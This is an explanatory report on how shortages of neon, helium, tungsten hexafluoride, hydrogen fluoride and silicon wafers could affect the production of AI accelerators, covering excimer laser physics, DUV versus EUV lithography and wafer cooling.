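# Shortages of neon, helium and other chip-making materials and the supply of AI hardware

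## How AI chips are made and why materials run short

Chip plants make semiconductors by laying thin films on silicon discs and carving patterns into them. The process uses about 500 chemicals, according to *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks. The world relies on a handful of producers for some of these materials. Conflict in Ukraine caused neon shortages in 2014–2015 and again in 2022, and war around the Strait of Hormuz disrupted helium supplies from Qatar in 2026.

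The chips that train and run AI models depend on the same materials. When supply fails, a chipmaker may simply pay more for its gas, or it may have to make fewer chips. If the loss is large enough and lasts long enough, it could slow the growth of the computing power available for AI. Examples of price rises are easy to find. Chen (2026), in *Semiconductor material prices surge across silicon wafers, specialty gases and advanced packaging*, blamed that summer's increases on growing demand, the conflict in the Middle East and tighter Chinese controls on mineral exports.

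### From wafer to accelerator

An AI accelerator is a chip built to run the calculations of AI models. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, is old but a convenient example, because researchers have taken one apart and measured its contents. It combines a processor from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), side by side on a slab of silicon wiring called an interposer, according to the market-research firm Yole Group. HBM feeds data to the processor much faster than ordinary memory could.

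Processors and memory chips both start as a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. *Purer than pure* (Roussilhe, Pirson and colleagues, 2025) traces how quartz becomes a wafer. Furnaces turn the quartz into silicon metal that is 98 to 99% pure. A chemical reactor refines this to about one foreign atom in a billion. Crystal growers then melt the refined silicon and draw out a single crystal with roughly one foreign atom in a hundred billion, and saws slice it into wafers.

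Deposition is the first step at the chip plant. In one common method, a gas reacts at the wafer's hot surface and leaves a solid film. Tungsten hexafluoride, for example, deposits tungsten in the tiny contacts between wires and transistors, and its fluorine is removed as waste. Another method, sputtering, knocks atoms off a metal plate (the "target") so that they settle on the wafer. Most copper wiring is grown in a plating bath.

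Lithography then marks which parts of the film will stay. A machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, and projects a pattern onto it. For many layers, the light comes from an excimer laser, a pulsed gas laser whose gas mixture is 90 to 98% neon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, which comes from tin plasma, and the machines that produce it use hydrogen instead of neon. A developer liquid then washes away part of the resist and leaves the pattern on the wafer.

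Etching removes the film wherever the resist no longer covers it. Chipmakers usually etch with a plasma of reactive gases, many of them containing fluorine, while helium flowing behind the wafer carries the heat away. Makers of flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, also use krypton and xenon to etch very deep, narrow holes, according to *Rare Gases (Krypton, Neon, Xenon)* (2022), a briefing by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). Between steps, the plant cleans the wafer with ultrapure water and acids. Hydrofluoric acid, which is hydrogen fluoride in water, is hard to do without because it dissolves silicon dioxide but barely affects the silicon underneath. The cycle then repeats for the next layer.

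An ordinary memory chip takes about 700 process steps, and HBM adds about 19 more, according to *HBM*, a page by the leading toolmaker Applied Materials. Most of the extra steps create wires that run vertically through the chip. The memory maker etches holes about 5 micrometres wide into the silicon, lines them with an insulator and fills them with metal, then flips the wafer over and removes material from the back until the ends of the wires show. SK hynix, one of the three HBM producers, uses copper for the wires and finishes the wafer by thinning, cutting and testing it, according to the server-hardware site ServeTheHome. Tiny solder bumps join up to 16 chips in a stack, and a liquid fills the gaps and then hardens, as described in KED Global's *SK Hynix bets on 3D HBM as next game-changer*.

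During packaging, workers and machines mount the processor and the HBM stacks on the interposer, fix the interposer to a circuit board a few centimetres wide, and add a way to remove heat. Few companies can do this. TSMC carries out roughly 90% of advanced packaging, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain. An older estimate puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge processor production at 92%. A gas shortage in Taiwan or South Korea is therefore a problem for AI hardware in particular, even if plants elsewhere have plenty.

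### What stays in the chip

The materials in a finished accelerator are a poor guide to what its makers depend on. Falk, Corrêa and colleagues (2025), in *From FLOPs to Footprints*, chemically analysed an A100 module and identified 32 elements. Copper made up about 91% of the mass, some 1.37 kg, and nearly all of it was in the heatsink. Copper also features heavily in a declaration by AMD (2025) for a different kind of processor that is also mounted on an interposer. Its copper lid is half the weight, and silicon is about 6%. The rest is mainly circuit board, with tin-silver solder, silica-filled epoxy resin, and traces of gold and palladium.

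Neon and helium appear in neither list. Chipmakers use them during production, along with hydrofluoric acid and photoresist, but none of these stay in the finished chip. The method of Falk and colleagues also could not have detected a gas. Chips do contain tungsten, but it too is missing from the 32 elements, probably because the films weigh so little. A material's absence from such a list therefore doesn't show whether production could continue without it.

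Recyclers can recover copper from scrapped accelerators, but neon can only be recovered at the laser that uses it. Because a chip plant uses up neon and other consumables continuously, its ability to keep running through a shortage depends on how many weeks of supply it has in store and how soon the next delivery comes.

### Rare, concentrated, expensive or missing

News reports use "shortage" for several different situations. One is geological rarity, which matters less than one might think. Xenon is rare, and a plant has to process more than 10 million cubic metres of air to get one cubic metre of it. Neon makes up 0.0018% of air, 200 times the share of xenon, and the atmosphere will not run out of it. Governments' lists of critical materials cover those that are important and at risk of disruption, whether or not they are rare. The US list of 60 critical minerals, for example, includes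 silicon, aluminium and copper (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

Concentrated production is a separate risk, and a serious one for neon. In 2017, the latest year with public data, about 40 plants worldwide could capture crude neon and only 18 could purify it. Buyers can also increase their risk by relying heavily on one source. Taiwan got nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). In these trade statistics, "rare gases" means helium, neon, krypton and xenon. Such concentration leaves buyers exposed, but it does no harm until something disrupts the supplier, which may not happen for years.

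In a physical shortage, a plant cannot get usable material at any price, and its tools stand idle. Prices can spike without this happening, so showing that a shortage occurred takes evidence other than a price chart, such as production cuts or missed chip deliveries.

There is good evidence that tungsten hexafluoride had a price spike and a real supply risk in 2026, but that evidence does not by itself establish that anyone made fewer chips. In June the South China Morning Post put the price of the 99.999% pure gas above 1,700 yuan (about $250) per kilogram, triple that of a year earlier. Two Japanese producers, Kanto Denka Kogyo and Central Glass, had already warned Samsung and other South Korean customers of possible disruption and were reportedly planning to suspend production in July, according to a Korean report relayed by the research firm TrendForce. In *China's Tungsten Controls Expose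 a Semiconductor Chokepoint*, Bazilian, Matisek and Owens (2026) noted that the gas was still available in mid-July, but they were worried about concentrated supply and the time it takes to approve a new source. The pressure continued into September, when Liu (2026) described surging demand from memory makers and soaring tungsten prices in *Tungsten hexafluoride supply chain alerts as Peric expands*.

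### By-products, purity and approval

A high price mostly does not bring out more neon quickly, even though the gas is in all air, because neon is a by-product. Steelmakers need huge volumes of oxygen, which they get from air separation units, plants that cool air until it turns liquid and split it into its gases. Neon comes off with the nitrogen, in a crude mixture with helium, and a separate plant purifies it. Only the largest units process enough air to make capture worthwhile; estimates of the threshold run from 800 to 1,000 tonnes of oxygen a day. Steelmakers decide how hard to run the units based on steel orders, with little regard for the price of neon. *Ukraine, Neon, and Semiconductors* (DeCarlo and Goodman, 2022), a briefing by two analysts at the US International Trade Commission, notes that China shut steel mills to clear the air before the 2022 Winter Olympics and that neon prices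 reportedly tripled.

Helium and hydrogen fluoride also depend on other industries. Qatar's helium is extracted from its natural gas, so disruptions to the gas industry also disrupt the helium supply. Making hydrogen fluoride requires sulfuric acid, which is made from sulfur, and the Hormuz crisis cut the world's sulfur supply. By spring 2026, Chinese hydrogen fluoride cost about 40% more than in January, according to Borecraft's *Samsung and SK hynix face a hydrofluoric acid cost shock from China*, though Borecraft is a small site and the figure deserves some caution.

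By-product supply can still grow. The JRC calculates that 40% of the relevant EU steel capacity is at plants that are large enough to produce rare gases but don't, so in theory their owners could add the equipment. Doing so takes one to three years, and previous rare-gas shortages lasted no more than two, so investors have good reason to fear that a new unit will open just as the price collapses.

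Purity requirements further limit which suppliers chip makers can use. Industrial grades of most materials are 95 to 99% pure, while semiconductor grade generally means better than 99.999%, or "five nines". The smaller the features on a chip, the more damage a speck of the wrong element can do. How much this restricts supply varies between materials. Only about 1% of the quartz mined in 2019 went into electronics, but two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, make more than half of the single-crystal wafers, so wafers are a bottleneck even though silicon is abundant. Gold refiners, by contrast, reach five nines with the same process they use for bullion. For neon, Roussilhe and colleagues found only a minor gap between the industrial and semiconductor grades, which suggests that neon is scarce more because of its link to steel and the small number of plants than because of the purity required.

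Even when a gas is pure enough, a chipmaker tests any new source against its own requirements before accepting it, a procedure called qualification. DeCarlo and Goodman put this at 3 to 18 months for a laser gas source, and a customer that switches sources must repeat it. Bazilian and colleagues give 18 to 24 months for tungsten hexafluoride. The caution makes sense because a bad batch can spoil wafers worth far more than the gas. But a plant that is about to run out may be unable to use gas sold on the open market, whereas a plant with two approved suppliers can move its orders at once.

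### Why small shortfalls cause large price rises

Supply responds slowly to higher prices, and demand responds weakly. Rare gases cost little compared with the multi-million operating costs of the industries that use them, so it would make no sense to idle a chip plant to save on neon. The JRC observed that these industries have little choice but to pay.

Economists measure the reaction of buyers by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. For an input to production, a textbook rule that goes back to Alfred Marshall and John Hicks gives it as

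e = kη + (1 − k)σ

Here k is the input's share of total cost, η is the elasticity of demand for the finished product, and σ measures how easily the producer can replace the input with something else. For a laser gas, k is tiny, so the first term is close to zero. The second term is also small in the short run because the gas has almost no substitutes. Replacing neon with helium, for instance, makes an excimer laser perform considerably worse. The elasticity of demand for the gas is therefore close to zero.

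If a tenth of supply disappears and producers cannot replace it, the price has to rise until buyers want a tenth less. If the elasticity e is constant, the price is multiplied by 0.9 to the power −1/e. With an elasticity of 1, the price rises by 11%. With an elasticity of 0.1 it nearly triples, and with 0.05 it goes up about eightfold. These elasticities are illustrative, and real markets are more complicated, but the calculation helps explain how a modest loss of supply can cause an alarming price rise.

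Such headlines can overstate the effect on chipmakers. Suppliers sell most rare gas under confidential long-term contracts, so the spot price can be higher than what a large chipmaker pays. Chip plants also don't have to bear a proportional share of a shortfall. In the United States, lamps take 53% of neon and semiconductors 32%, according to *Helium and Rare Gases* (Goodin, 2026), a summary for the US Geological Survey. Lamp makers will presumably stop buying neon before chipmakers do, although gas meant for lamps may need further purification before chip plants can use it. Worldwide, less neon can be diverted to chip plants, since the JRC estimates that lithography already accounts for about three quarters of demand. Given time, the chip industry also finds ways to use less.

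A very high price is thus weak evidence of lost chip production. The price climbs so far precisely because the plants keep buying.

### The main materials

| Material | Main use | Main producing countries | Latest disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | Cooling wafers during etching | United States, Qatar | 2026: war disrupts Qatari output (Hsiao) |
| Neon | Bulk of the gas in excimer lasers | China, Ukraine (until 2022), United States, EU | Since 2022: war in Ukraine; supply from Russia and Ukraine still limited in 2025 (Goodin) |
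| Krypton and xenon | Etching of flash memory | China, Russia, Ukraine, United States, EU | As for neon |
| Tungsten hexafluoride | Depositing tungsten | China (also the leading source of tungsten), Japan | 2026: Chinese export controls, reported Japanese exits, tripled price (Bazilian and colleagues; South China Morning Post) |
| Hydrogen fluoride | Cleaning and etching | China (raw material), South Korea (purification) | 2026: dearer sulfuric acid (Borecraft) |
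| Silicon wafers | Base of every chip | Japan | 2026: price rises (Chen) |

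## Why lithography lasers need neon

Neon makes up most of the gas in excimer lasers, but its atoms don't emit the deep ultraviolet (DUV) light that prints the chip. The trade magazine R&D World describes neon's role in producing that light as indirect. The harm a neon shortage could do therefore depends on whether another gas could replace neon and on how much of a modern chip these lasers still print.

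### How an excimer laser makes light

The core of an excimer laser is a sealed metal chamber that holds the gas and two long electrodes. Rokni, Watson and Tammadge's *Fluorine control system for excimer lasers*, a 1990s patent of the American laser maker Cymer, describes a typical chamber with electrodes about 70 cm long and 1.6 cm apart and gas at three times atmospheric pressure. In a krypton fluoride (KrF) laser, the gas is roughly 1% krypton, 0.1% fluorine and 99% neon. An argon fluoride (ArF) laser uses 3 to 4% argon instead of krypton. SPIE's *Noble gases and the shock of war* gives a more recent figure of 96 to 97.5% for neon's share.

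Each pulse begins with about 20,000 volts between the electrodes. The laser has already ionised a little of the gas, so it contains some free electrons. The voltage accelerates these electrons, they knock more electrons out of the atoms they hit, and within tens of nanoseconds a large current flows across the gap.

Argon does not normally react with fluorine, because its outer shell of electrons is full. A collision in the discharge can change this by lifting one of the atom's electrons to a higher energy level or by removing it altogether. University of Lucknow's *Excimer Lasers*, a set of lecture notes, likens an excited argon atom to potassium, a metal with a single outer electron that reacts vigorously with fluorine. Other electrons in the discharge attach to fluorine molecules and split them, which produces negative fluorine ions. Argon fluoride then forms by several routes, including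 these two:

Ar* + F₂ → ArF* + F

Ar⁺ + F⁻ + M → ArF* + M

The asterisk marks an excited atom or molecule, and M is any nearby third particle. Krypton fluoride forms in much the same way.

ArF* is the excimer, a molecule that holds together only while it is excited. Once it emits its energy as light, the argon and fluorine atoms repel each other and separate. The RP Photonics encyclopedia entry *Excimer Lasers* calls this lower state "anti-binding". Because the atoms separate, the lower state stays practically empty, which helps because a laser amplifies light only while more molecules are in the upper state than in the lower one. Light passing through the gas triggers more and more molecules to emit, and reflectors at the two ends send part of it back for another pass. The wavelength is 193 nm for argon fluoride and 248 nm for krypton fluoride.

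The flash ends within tens of nanoseconds. A fan then blows the gas out of the gap at 13 to 25 metres per second before the next pulse. In the lasers of the 1990s, pulses came a thousandth of a second apart.

### What neon does in the mixture

The two ions need a third particle to react because ions of opposite charge speed up as they approach each other, and they fly apart again unless something carries off the surplus energy. Neon makes up around 97% of the particles in the chamber, so the third particle is nearly always a neon atom. A gas with this role is called a buffer gas.

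Neon also keeps the discharge even. Fluorine captures free electrons so readily that a thin layer beside the negative electrode has hardly any left, which makes the discharge less stable. In a bad case, the current narrows into an arc instead of filling the gap between the electrodes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of ArF excimer laser system discharge characteristics in different buffer gases*, simulated single pulses with neon and with helium. The electron-poor layer was 7 micrometres thick with neon and 15 with helium. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to neon atoms needing less energy to excite than helium atoms. An excited atom can lose an electron in a further collision, which replaces some of the electrons that fluorine captures. The flash of light also lasted 25 nanoseconds with neon and 15 with helium, so its energy was less concentrated with neon and would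 wear out the optics more slowly.

Many of these lasers also contain a trace of xenon, whose benefit depends partly on the neon. Excited neon atoms can pair up and emit ultraviolet light at 85 nm, which can ionise xenon and so supply extra electrons early in the pulse. In the simulation, adding xenon roughly doubled the peak density of the laser light. The helium mixture had no comparable source of early ultraviolet light.

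An even discharge matters to a chipmaker because each spot on the wafer receives its dose of light from many pulses. Rokni and colleagues describe bursts of about 300 pulses, all meant to have the same energy. If the energy drifts, some lines on the chip come out too wide or too narrow. This is presumably why DeCarlo and Goodman wrote that neon helps to minimise defects and increases the number of usable chips.

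### Why the laser keeps needing more

Lasers use up neon, even though the discharge leaves it chemically unchanged, because the gas mixture around it degrades. Jabil's *Role of gases in semiconductor manufacturing*, a supply note from an electronics manufacturer, wrongly attributes this to "degradation" of the neon. Fluorine, the most reactive element, attacks the inside of the chamber even though the manufacturer uses nickel-coated metal and treats it with fluorine beforehand. Dunstan, O'Brien and colleagues (2008) add in *Laser gas injection system*, a Cymer patent application, that these reactions leave solid debris, and that carbon compounds and traces of air also build up. The laser then needs an increasingly high voltage to produce the same pulse, and the power supply's voltage is limited.

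In the 1990s lasers, the fluorine concentration fell from about 0.11% to 0.09% over one to a few hours. A valve then let in a little new gas, which was 1% fluorine, 1% krypton and 98% neon. At a typical average rate of 180 cubic centimetres an hour, two hours' worth of this gas replaced 6 milligrams of fluorine and added about 350 cubic centimetres of neon. The laser also had to release old gas to keep the pressure steady. In Rokni and colleagues' design, a scrubber removed the fluorine from the old gas, and the rest, almost all neon, went into the air.

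Neon flushes contaminants from the chamber as it flows out, so Dunstan and colleagues propose injecting extra neon along with the fluorine, in doses of less than 2% of the chamber's pressure.

Injections slow the build-up of contaminants but don't stop it, so operators of the older lasers had to stop the lithography machine every 5 to 10 days and replace all the gas. Laser makers have since spaced these refills so far apart that they account for very little of the gas used, according to *How One Light Source Manufacturer Overcame The 2015 Neon Crisis*, by Cymer managers Cacouris and Rausa. Most of the neon now leaves the laser in small doses while the machine is printing.

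Neon consumption rises and falls with production but doesn't drop to zero. The old lasers used about 600 cubic centimetres of gas an hour when firing continuously, and still needed 60 when idle with the fan off. A plant can't rely on the gas already in the chambers during a supply interruption, because the fluorine runs low within hours and replacing it takes more of the neon mixture. However, plants can recover neon from the exhaust, which is still more than 95% neon, and better control software can reduce gas injections.

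### Why helium is a poor replacement

A buffer gas has to be stable in contact with fluorine, which rules out nearly everything except the noble gases. Argon, krypton and xenon form light-emitting molecules of their own with fluorine, and krypton and xenon are also scarcer than neon, which leaves helium as the alternative to neon.

Sources disagree about how much worse a laser runs on helium than on neon. Cacouris and Rausa report that helium reduces efficiency significantly, but they give no number. Gabzdyl (1994), in *Gas mixtures for excimer lasers*, a patent of the gas company BOC, puts the power with helium at 60 to 70% of the power with neon. Wang and colleagues found no clear advantage for neon in energy or efficiency, and they cite older studies that agree. In their view, the reason to use neon is its steadier discharge.

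The simulation is simplified to one dimension, and the two mixtures differed in more than the buffer gas. Argon and fluorine together made up 8% of the helium mixture but less than 3% of the neon mixture. The result may therefore show only that a helium laser can match a neon one when its mixture contains a larger share of argon and fluorine.

If the 60 to 70% figure held for a modern lithography laser, an exposure limited by the laser's power would take about one and a half times as long, and the machine would finish fewer wafers a day. A chipmaker with no neon might well accept that, but a loss of stability would be harder to accept. ArF lasers can run on mostly helium, and those used for eye surgery typically do, according to the gas supplier Coregas. But those lasers remove thin layers of tissue, whereas a lithography laser has to keep its light within an extremely narrow band of wavelengths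 and repeat the same pulse again and again.

A blend of helium and neon looks more promising. Gabzdyl got up to 30% more power from a KrF laser with 30% helium and 70% neon in the buffer gas than with neon alone, at the same pressure and voltage. Such a blend would cut the neon in each filling by almost a third, which suggests that helium can replace some of the neon. However, Gabzdyl's patent is more than thirty years old, and its tests cover power but not bandwidth or pulse-to-pulse stability.

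When neon ran short in 2015, the laser maker Cymer reduced gas consumption, approved additional suppliers and worked on recycling. Cacouris and Rausa do not list a different buffer gas among its measures. Even a change to the gas-control software normally takes six to nine months of stability tests, and a new gas would probably take longer. A substitute for neon may be physically possible, but a chipmaker could hardly adopt one before a typical shortage ended.

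### How fine a pattern 193 nm light can print

The wavelength limits how close together a lithography machine can print two lines. Engineers usually express this as the half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next in a regular pattern. The smallest half-pitch in a single exposure follows from a formula known as the Rayleigh criterion:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The best DUV machines reach 1.35, according to *Lenses and mirrors*, a page by ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines. Values above 1 are possible because a film of water fills the gap between the lens and the wafer. The factor k₁, which cannot go below 0.25, covers everything else about the process, including the photoresist and how the machine lights the pattern.

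With light of 193 nm, an aperture of 1.35 and a good but realistic k₁ of 0.28, the formula gives

0.28 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 40 nm

According to Laser Focus World's *Production optical lithography equipment accomplishes the seemingly impossible* (2008), ASML's XT:1900i could resolve 40 nm, and its successor, the XT:1950i, could resolve 38 nm with a numerical aperture of 1.35. That gives the XT:1950i a k₁ of about 0.27. Even the theoretical minimum of 0.25 would give only 36 nm, so a single exposure at this wavelength could get almost no finer.

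Chipmakers got around the limit with multiple patterning, building up one layer from several simpler patterns. If a design needs lines every 40 nm but the machine can only print them every 80 nm, the plant first prints and etches every second line. It then coats the wafer with fresh photoresist, shifts the pattern by 40 nm and prints the lines in between. The two patterns have to line up to within a few nanometres. In another version, the plant prints the lines once, grows a thin film on both sides of each, and removes the original lines, which leaves twice as many lines made of film.

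All this takes time and materials. Fomenkov, Hsu and van Es describe in *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law* how the finest 193 nm patterns came to require several masks (the plates that carry the pattern) and many passes through the machine. Each extra exposure uses more laser pulses and so more neon. The film method needs fewer exposures, but it adds deposition and etching steps, which consume other gases.

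### EUV light without neon

EUV lithography avoids much of this by using a far shorter wavelength, 13.5 nm. The newest machines have a numerical aperture of 0.55, for which the formula gives a half-pitch of about 7 nm at the same k₁ of 0.28.

To make the tin plasma that emits EUV light, a generator shoots molten tin droplets, each about 25 micrometres across, through the source at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake shape, and a stronger one vaporises it. The machine repeats this 50,000 times a second, according to ASML's *Light and lasers*. TRUMPF, which makes the laser, explains in *Generation of EUV radiation using a CO2 high-power laser system and tin* that the pulses come from a carbon dioxide laser, not an excimer laser.

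Jabil states that EUV equipment doesn't use neon, although some coverage of the war in Ukraine mistakenly listed EUV among the processes that need it as a laser gas. VerWey points out in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* that all of the most advanced AI chips contain parts printed with EUV, but this doesn't mean that AI hardware no longer depends on neon.

### The DUV layers in an AI accelerator

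A chipmaker uses EUV only for the layers with the finest patterns. The published counts of EUV layers in processors come from *ASML and TSMC Reveal More Details About 3nm Process Technology* (Tom's Hardware), which quotes ASML's chief executive at the time, and *Samsung's 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (TrendForce, 2024). The counts for DRAM, the type of memory chip in HBM stacks, come from *SK hynix ramps 1c DRAM to 6 EUV layers* (TweakTown) and further TrendForce coverage. The labels 1b and 1c refer to successive generations of DRAM.

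| Process | Type of chip | EUV layers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N5 | Processor | More than 10 | Tom's Hardware |
| TSMC N3 | Processor | More than 20 | Tom's Hardware |
| Samsung 3 nm | Processor | 20 | TrendForce |
| Samsung 2 nm | Processor | High twenties (expected) | TrendForce |
| SK hynix 1b | DRAM | 4 | TweakTown |
| SK hynix 1c | DRAM | 5 or more | TweakTown |
| Samsung 1c | DRAM | More than 5 (planned) | TrendForce |

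Chipmakers seldom publish the total number of layers, so the number printed with DUV has to be inferred. If a processor has 80 patterned layers and EUV prints 28 of them, the other 52 are left to DUV lasers and, for the coarsest patterns, older machines with mercury lamps. The 80 is an assumption, but any plausible total leaves many layers for DUV. For example, the wires near the top of a chip are much wider than 40 nm, so a single DUV exposure can print them, and using EUV would only add to the cost.

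The inference is safer for memory. TrendForce reported in 2026 that SK hynix builds HBM4, the current generation of HBM, from 1b chips, while Samsung uses 1c. By the counts in the table, SK hynix's chips have four EUV layers and Samsung's just over five, though both go through hundreds of process steps. Micron, the third HBM producer, introduced its first EUV-based DRAM only in 2025, according to TrendForce, so its earlier generations used no EUV. An accelerator with many stacked memory chips therefore contains a lot of silicon patterned mostly with neon-filled lasers.

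Chipmakers are shifting from DUV towards EUV. ASML's chief executive said EUV use is growing because a single EUV exposure can replace multiple DUV ones. This saves neon on every layer that switches. The newer 1c chips made up around 13% of SK hynix's DRAM production in the second quarter of 2026, and TrendForce relayed a projection of 34% for the fourth. TSMC intends to use the EUV machines with the 0.55 aperture in volume production from 2030 and expects the number of layers that need them to rise. The amount of neon used to make each chip could therefore fall, unless the designs also add DUV layers.

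But a wafer needs all of its layers, so if a plant ran out of laser gas, its most advanced wafers would stop at their next DUV step even if every EUV machine were working. Estimates that sort chips by generation can obscure this. One that Evertiq relayed in 2022 linked neon mainly to older processes, from 180 nm down to the 10-nanometre range, which accounted for about 75% of the capacity of the world's contract chipmakers. That figure leaves out the plants that make the processors for AI accelerators, which also need neon.

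## What helium, tungsten gas and other scarce materials do in chip plants

A chip plant needs neon mainly for its lithography lasers, but it uses helium in many kinds of machine. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to USGS Request for Comment on Helium Supply Risks* (2023) list cooling, carrying other gases, lithography, vacuum chambers and cleaning, and add that helium has no substitute in many of these uses. The association lobbies for American chipmakers and wanted the government to put them first in a shortage, so it had reason to stress how badly they need the gas. The engineering evidence that helium has no substitute is stronger for some uses than for others.

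### How helium cools a wafer

During plasma etching, an electric field drives ions into the wafer, and most of their energy turns into heat. Enigmatic Consulting's *HDP Reactor Implementation Issues*, a tutorial on a deposition process that heats the wafer in the same way, gives the power as 500 to 1,000 watts for a 200 mm wafer. The chamber is close to a vacuum, so there is little gas to carry the heat away. The wafer would have to be hotter than 500 °C to radiate heat as fast as it absorbed it.

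A wafer resting on a cooled plate, called a chuck, transfers heat to it poorly because two hard surfaces touch at only a few points. According to the patent *Wafer cooling and temperature control for a plasma etching system*, a wafer can easily run 100 °C or more hotter than its chuck. If the wafer is weakly clamped, its temperature also takes tens of seconds to settle, so it drifts during the etch. That is a problem because etching speed and the shape of the holes both depend on temperature.

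Toolmakers therefore let gas into the gap behind the wafer. In tests described in another patent, from the European Patent Office, the gas carried more of the heat than the rubber pad under the wafer. A pressure of 5 to 10 torr, around 1% of atmospheric pressure, is enough to improve cooling considerably. But 10 torr pushes the wafer up with a force of about 75 times its weight, so most machines hold it down with an electrostatic chuck, which attracts the wafer using around 500 volts. Channels in the chuck spread the helium evenly. Some leaks out at the wafer's edge, which is one reason to use a gas that won't react with anything in the chamber.

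### How much better helium is than other gases

Engineers Edge's *Thermal Conductivity of Gases Chart* gives these values at 27 °C:

| Gas | Thermal conductivity (milliwatts per metre per kelvin) | Helium's conductivity relative to this gas |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 186.9 | 0.8 times |
| Helium | 156.7 | – |
| Neon | 49.8 | 3.1 times |
| Nitrogen | 26.0 | 6.0 times |
| Argon | 17.9 | 8.8 times |

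Helium and hydrogen conduct heat far better than most other gases. Most gases have a thermal conductivity between 10 and 30 milliwatts per metre-kelvin, according to Electronics Cooling's *The thermal conductivity of gases* (1998).

The reason is that helium atoms are light and small. Bich, Millat and Vogel (1990), in *The viscosity and thermal conductivity of pure monatomic gases*, calculated reference values for the noble gases from a formula in which

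conductivity ∝ √(T/M) / (σ²Ω)

T is the temperature, M is the mass of the atom, σ is its diameter in collisions, and Ω corrects for the forces between atoms. An argon atom is ten times as heavy as a helium atom, which by itself makes helium about 3.2 times as conductive as argon. The rest of the difference arises because argon atoms are larger and attract each other more strongly.

Pressure barely affects the result of this formula as long as the helium atoms collide mostly with each other. But at 10 torr, an atom travels roughly 15 micrometres between collisions, and the gap behind the wafer can be narrower than that where the wafer nearly touches the chuck. Many atoms then fly straight from one surface to the other, and the cooling depends on how fast they move and how much energy they exchange at each surface.

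Helium is fast but poor at exchanging energy. *Vacuum Technology for Superconducting Devices* (2015) gives typical accommodation coefficients, the fraction of the greatest possible energy exchange that takes place when gas meets a surface. They are 0.9 for argon, 0.8 for nitrogen and only 0.4 for helium. If both surfaces have the same coefficient a, the heat flow between them at a given pressure is proportional to a/(2 − a) and, for noble gases, to 1/√M. For helium compared with argon, that gives

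(0.25 × 3.2) / 0.82 ≈ 1

In an extremely narrow gap, argon would cool the wafer about as well as helium. Helium's advantage is also smaller than its conductivity suggests when the gas cools tiny particles. In *Nucleation of titanium nanoparticles in an oxygen-starved environment, I* (2018), replacing argon entirely with helium raises the gas's thermal conductivity by 780%, but the particles' calculated cooling rate by only 31%.

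A real wafer lies between the two extremes, because the channels and any bowing leave wider gaps where helium cools much better. The coefficients also depend on the surfaces, so only tests on an actual chuck could show how much cooling a plant would lose. Still, the ninefold difference in the table probably exaggerates helium's advantage over argon in this job.

The toolmaker Lam is more pessimistic. Its Semiconductor Engineering article, *Using Less Helium In Semiconductor Manufacturing*, argues from the conductivity figures that any practical replacement would remove heat more slowly, so plants might have to lengthen their cooling steps and would finish fewer wafers. Hydrogen conducts heat better than helium, but it is flammable and would react in the plasma. Nitrogen can also react in the plasma. Argon is less likely to react and is plentiful, which makes it the obvious candidate, but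 a chipmaker would have to retest every etching recipe with it. Other gases would therefore work to some extent, but none is a ready substitute for helium in wafer cooling.

Neon is a worse substitute for helium than its place in the table suggests, because the world produces too little neon for it to replace helium. By Goodin's figures, the world produces about 190 million cubic metres of helium a year and 0.8 million of neon. In the United States, semiconductors, fibre optics and controlled atmospheres together use about 9 million cubic metres of helium, roughly eleven times the world's output of neon. Neon might also cost 10,000 times as much as helium, the physicist Moses Chan told Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), though he was guessing aloud.

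### Carrying gases, purging and finding leaks

In deposition, helium often serves as a carrier gas that sweeps a reactive vapour to the wafer. Goodin notes that helium and the other noble gases can replace one another where the only requirement is an inert atmosphere. The choice of gas matters more in a plasma, because the carrier gas affects the discharge. *Chemical and Physical Effects of the Carrier Gas* (2016) describes an experiment that deposited coatings from two fluorocarbon liquids, using either argon or helium as the carrier gas. Argon produced a discharge of thin filaments, and the coatings grew faster and rougher. Helium produced a more even glow, but a little oxygen got into the coatings. Only the argon coatings repelled water strongly. The coatings were not chip films and were made at atmospheric pressure, but a chipmaker changing its carrier gas would have to check for similar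 effects.

Helium is easier to replace in purging. Excimer lasers once used 80 to 160 cubic metres of helium each per year to sweep reactive gases away from their optics. The Japanese laser maker Gigaphoton switched to nitrogen and reported the same performance after a trial at a chip plant, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Gigaphoton eliminates helium in laser lithography purge process*. The company estimated that all such lasers together used about 100,000 cubic metres a year. That is 0.05% of today's helium production, so the switch did little to reduce overall demand.

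Helium is also useful for finding leaks because its atoms are small, according to TrendForce. Engineers pump the air out of a chamber and spray helium around its joints, and a detector inside the vacuum system picks up any atoms that get in. Diluted hydrogen can replace helium in some of these tests. Since plants test for leaks mostly when they install or repair a machine, a shortage of helium for testing would delay new capacity before it stopped a running production line.

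### Whether EUV machines need helium

News coverage often connects helium with EUV lithography. Helium is chemically inert and doesn't etch anything, but Zafar (2026), in *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June*, wrote that it etches wafers as well as cooling EUV machines.

The cooling claim also looks doubtful, because the main gas in an EUV machine is hydrogen. High flows of low-pressure hydrogen keep contaminants off the mirrors, according to imec's *Edwards new hydrogen recovery system reduces costs risks and environmental impact*. Course material for ASML employees, quoted by Fred Chen in *ASML employees learning about plasmas for EUV*, gives the pressure around the optics as about 5 pascals, or one twenty-thousandth of atmospheric pressure. The pump maker Edwards designed its recovery system for 660 litres of hydrogen a minute, or about 950 cubic metres a day.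 The newest machines need more, according to Ma (2024).

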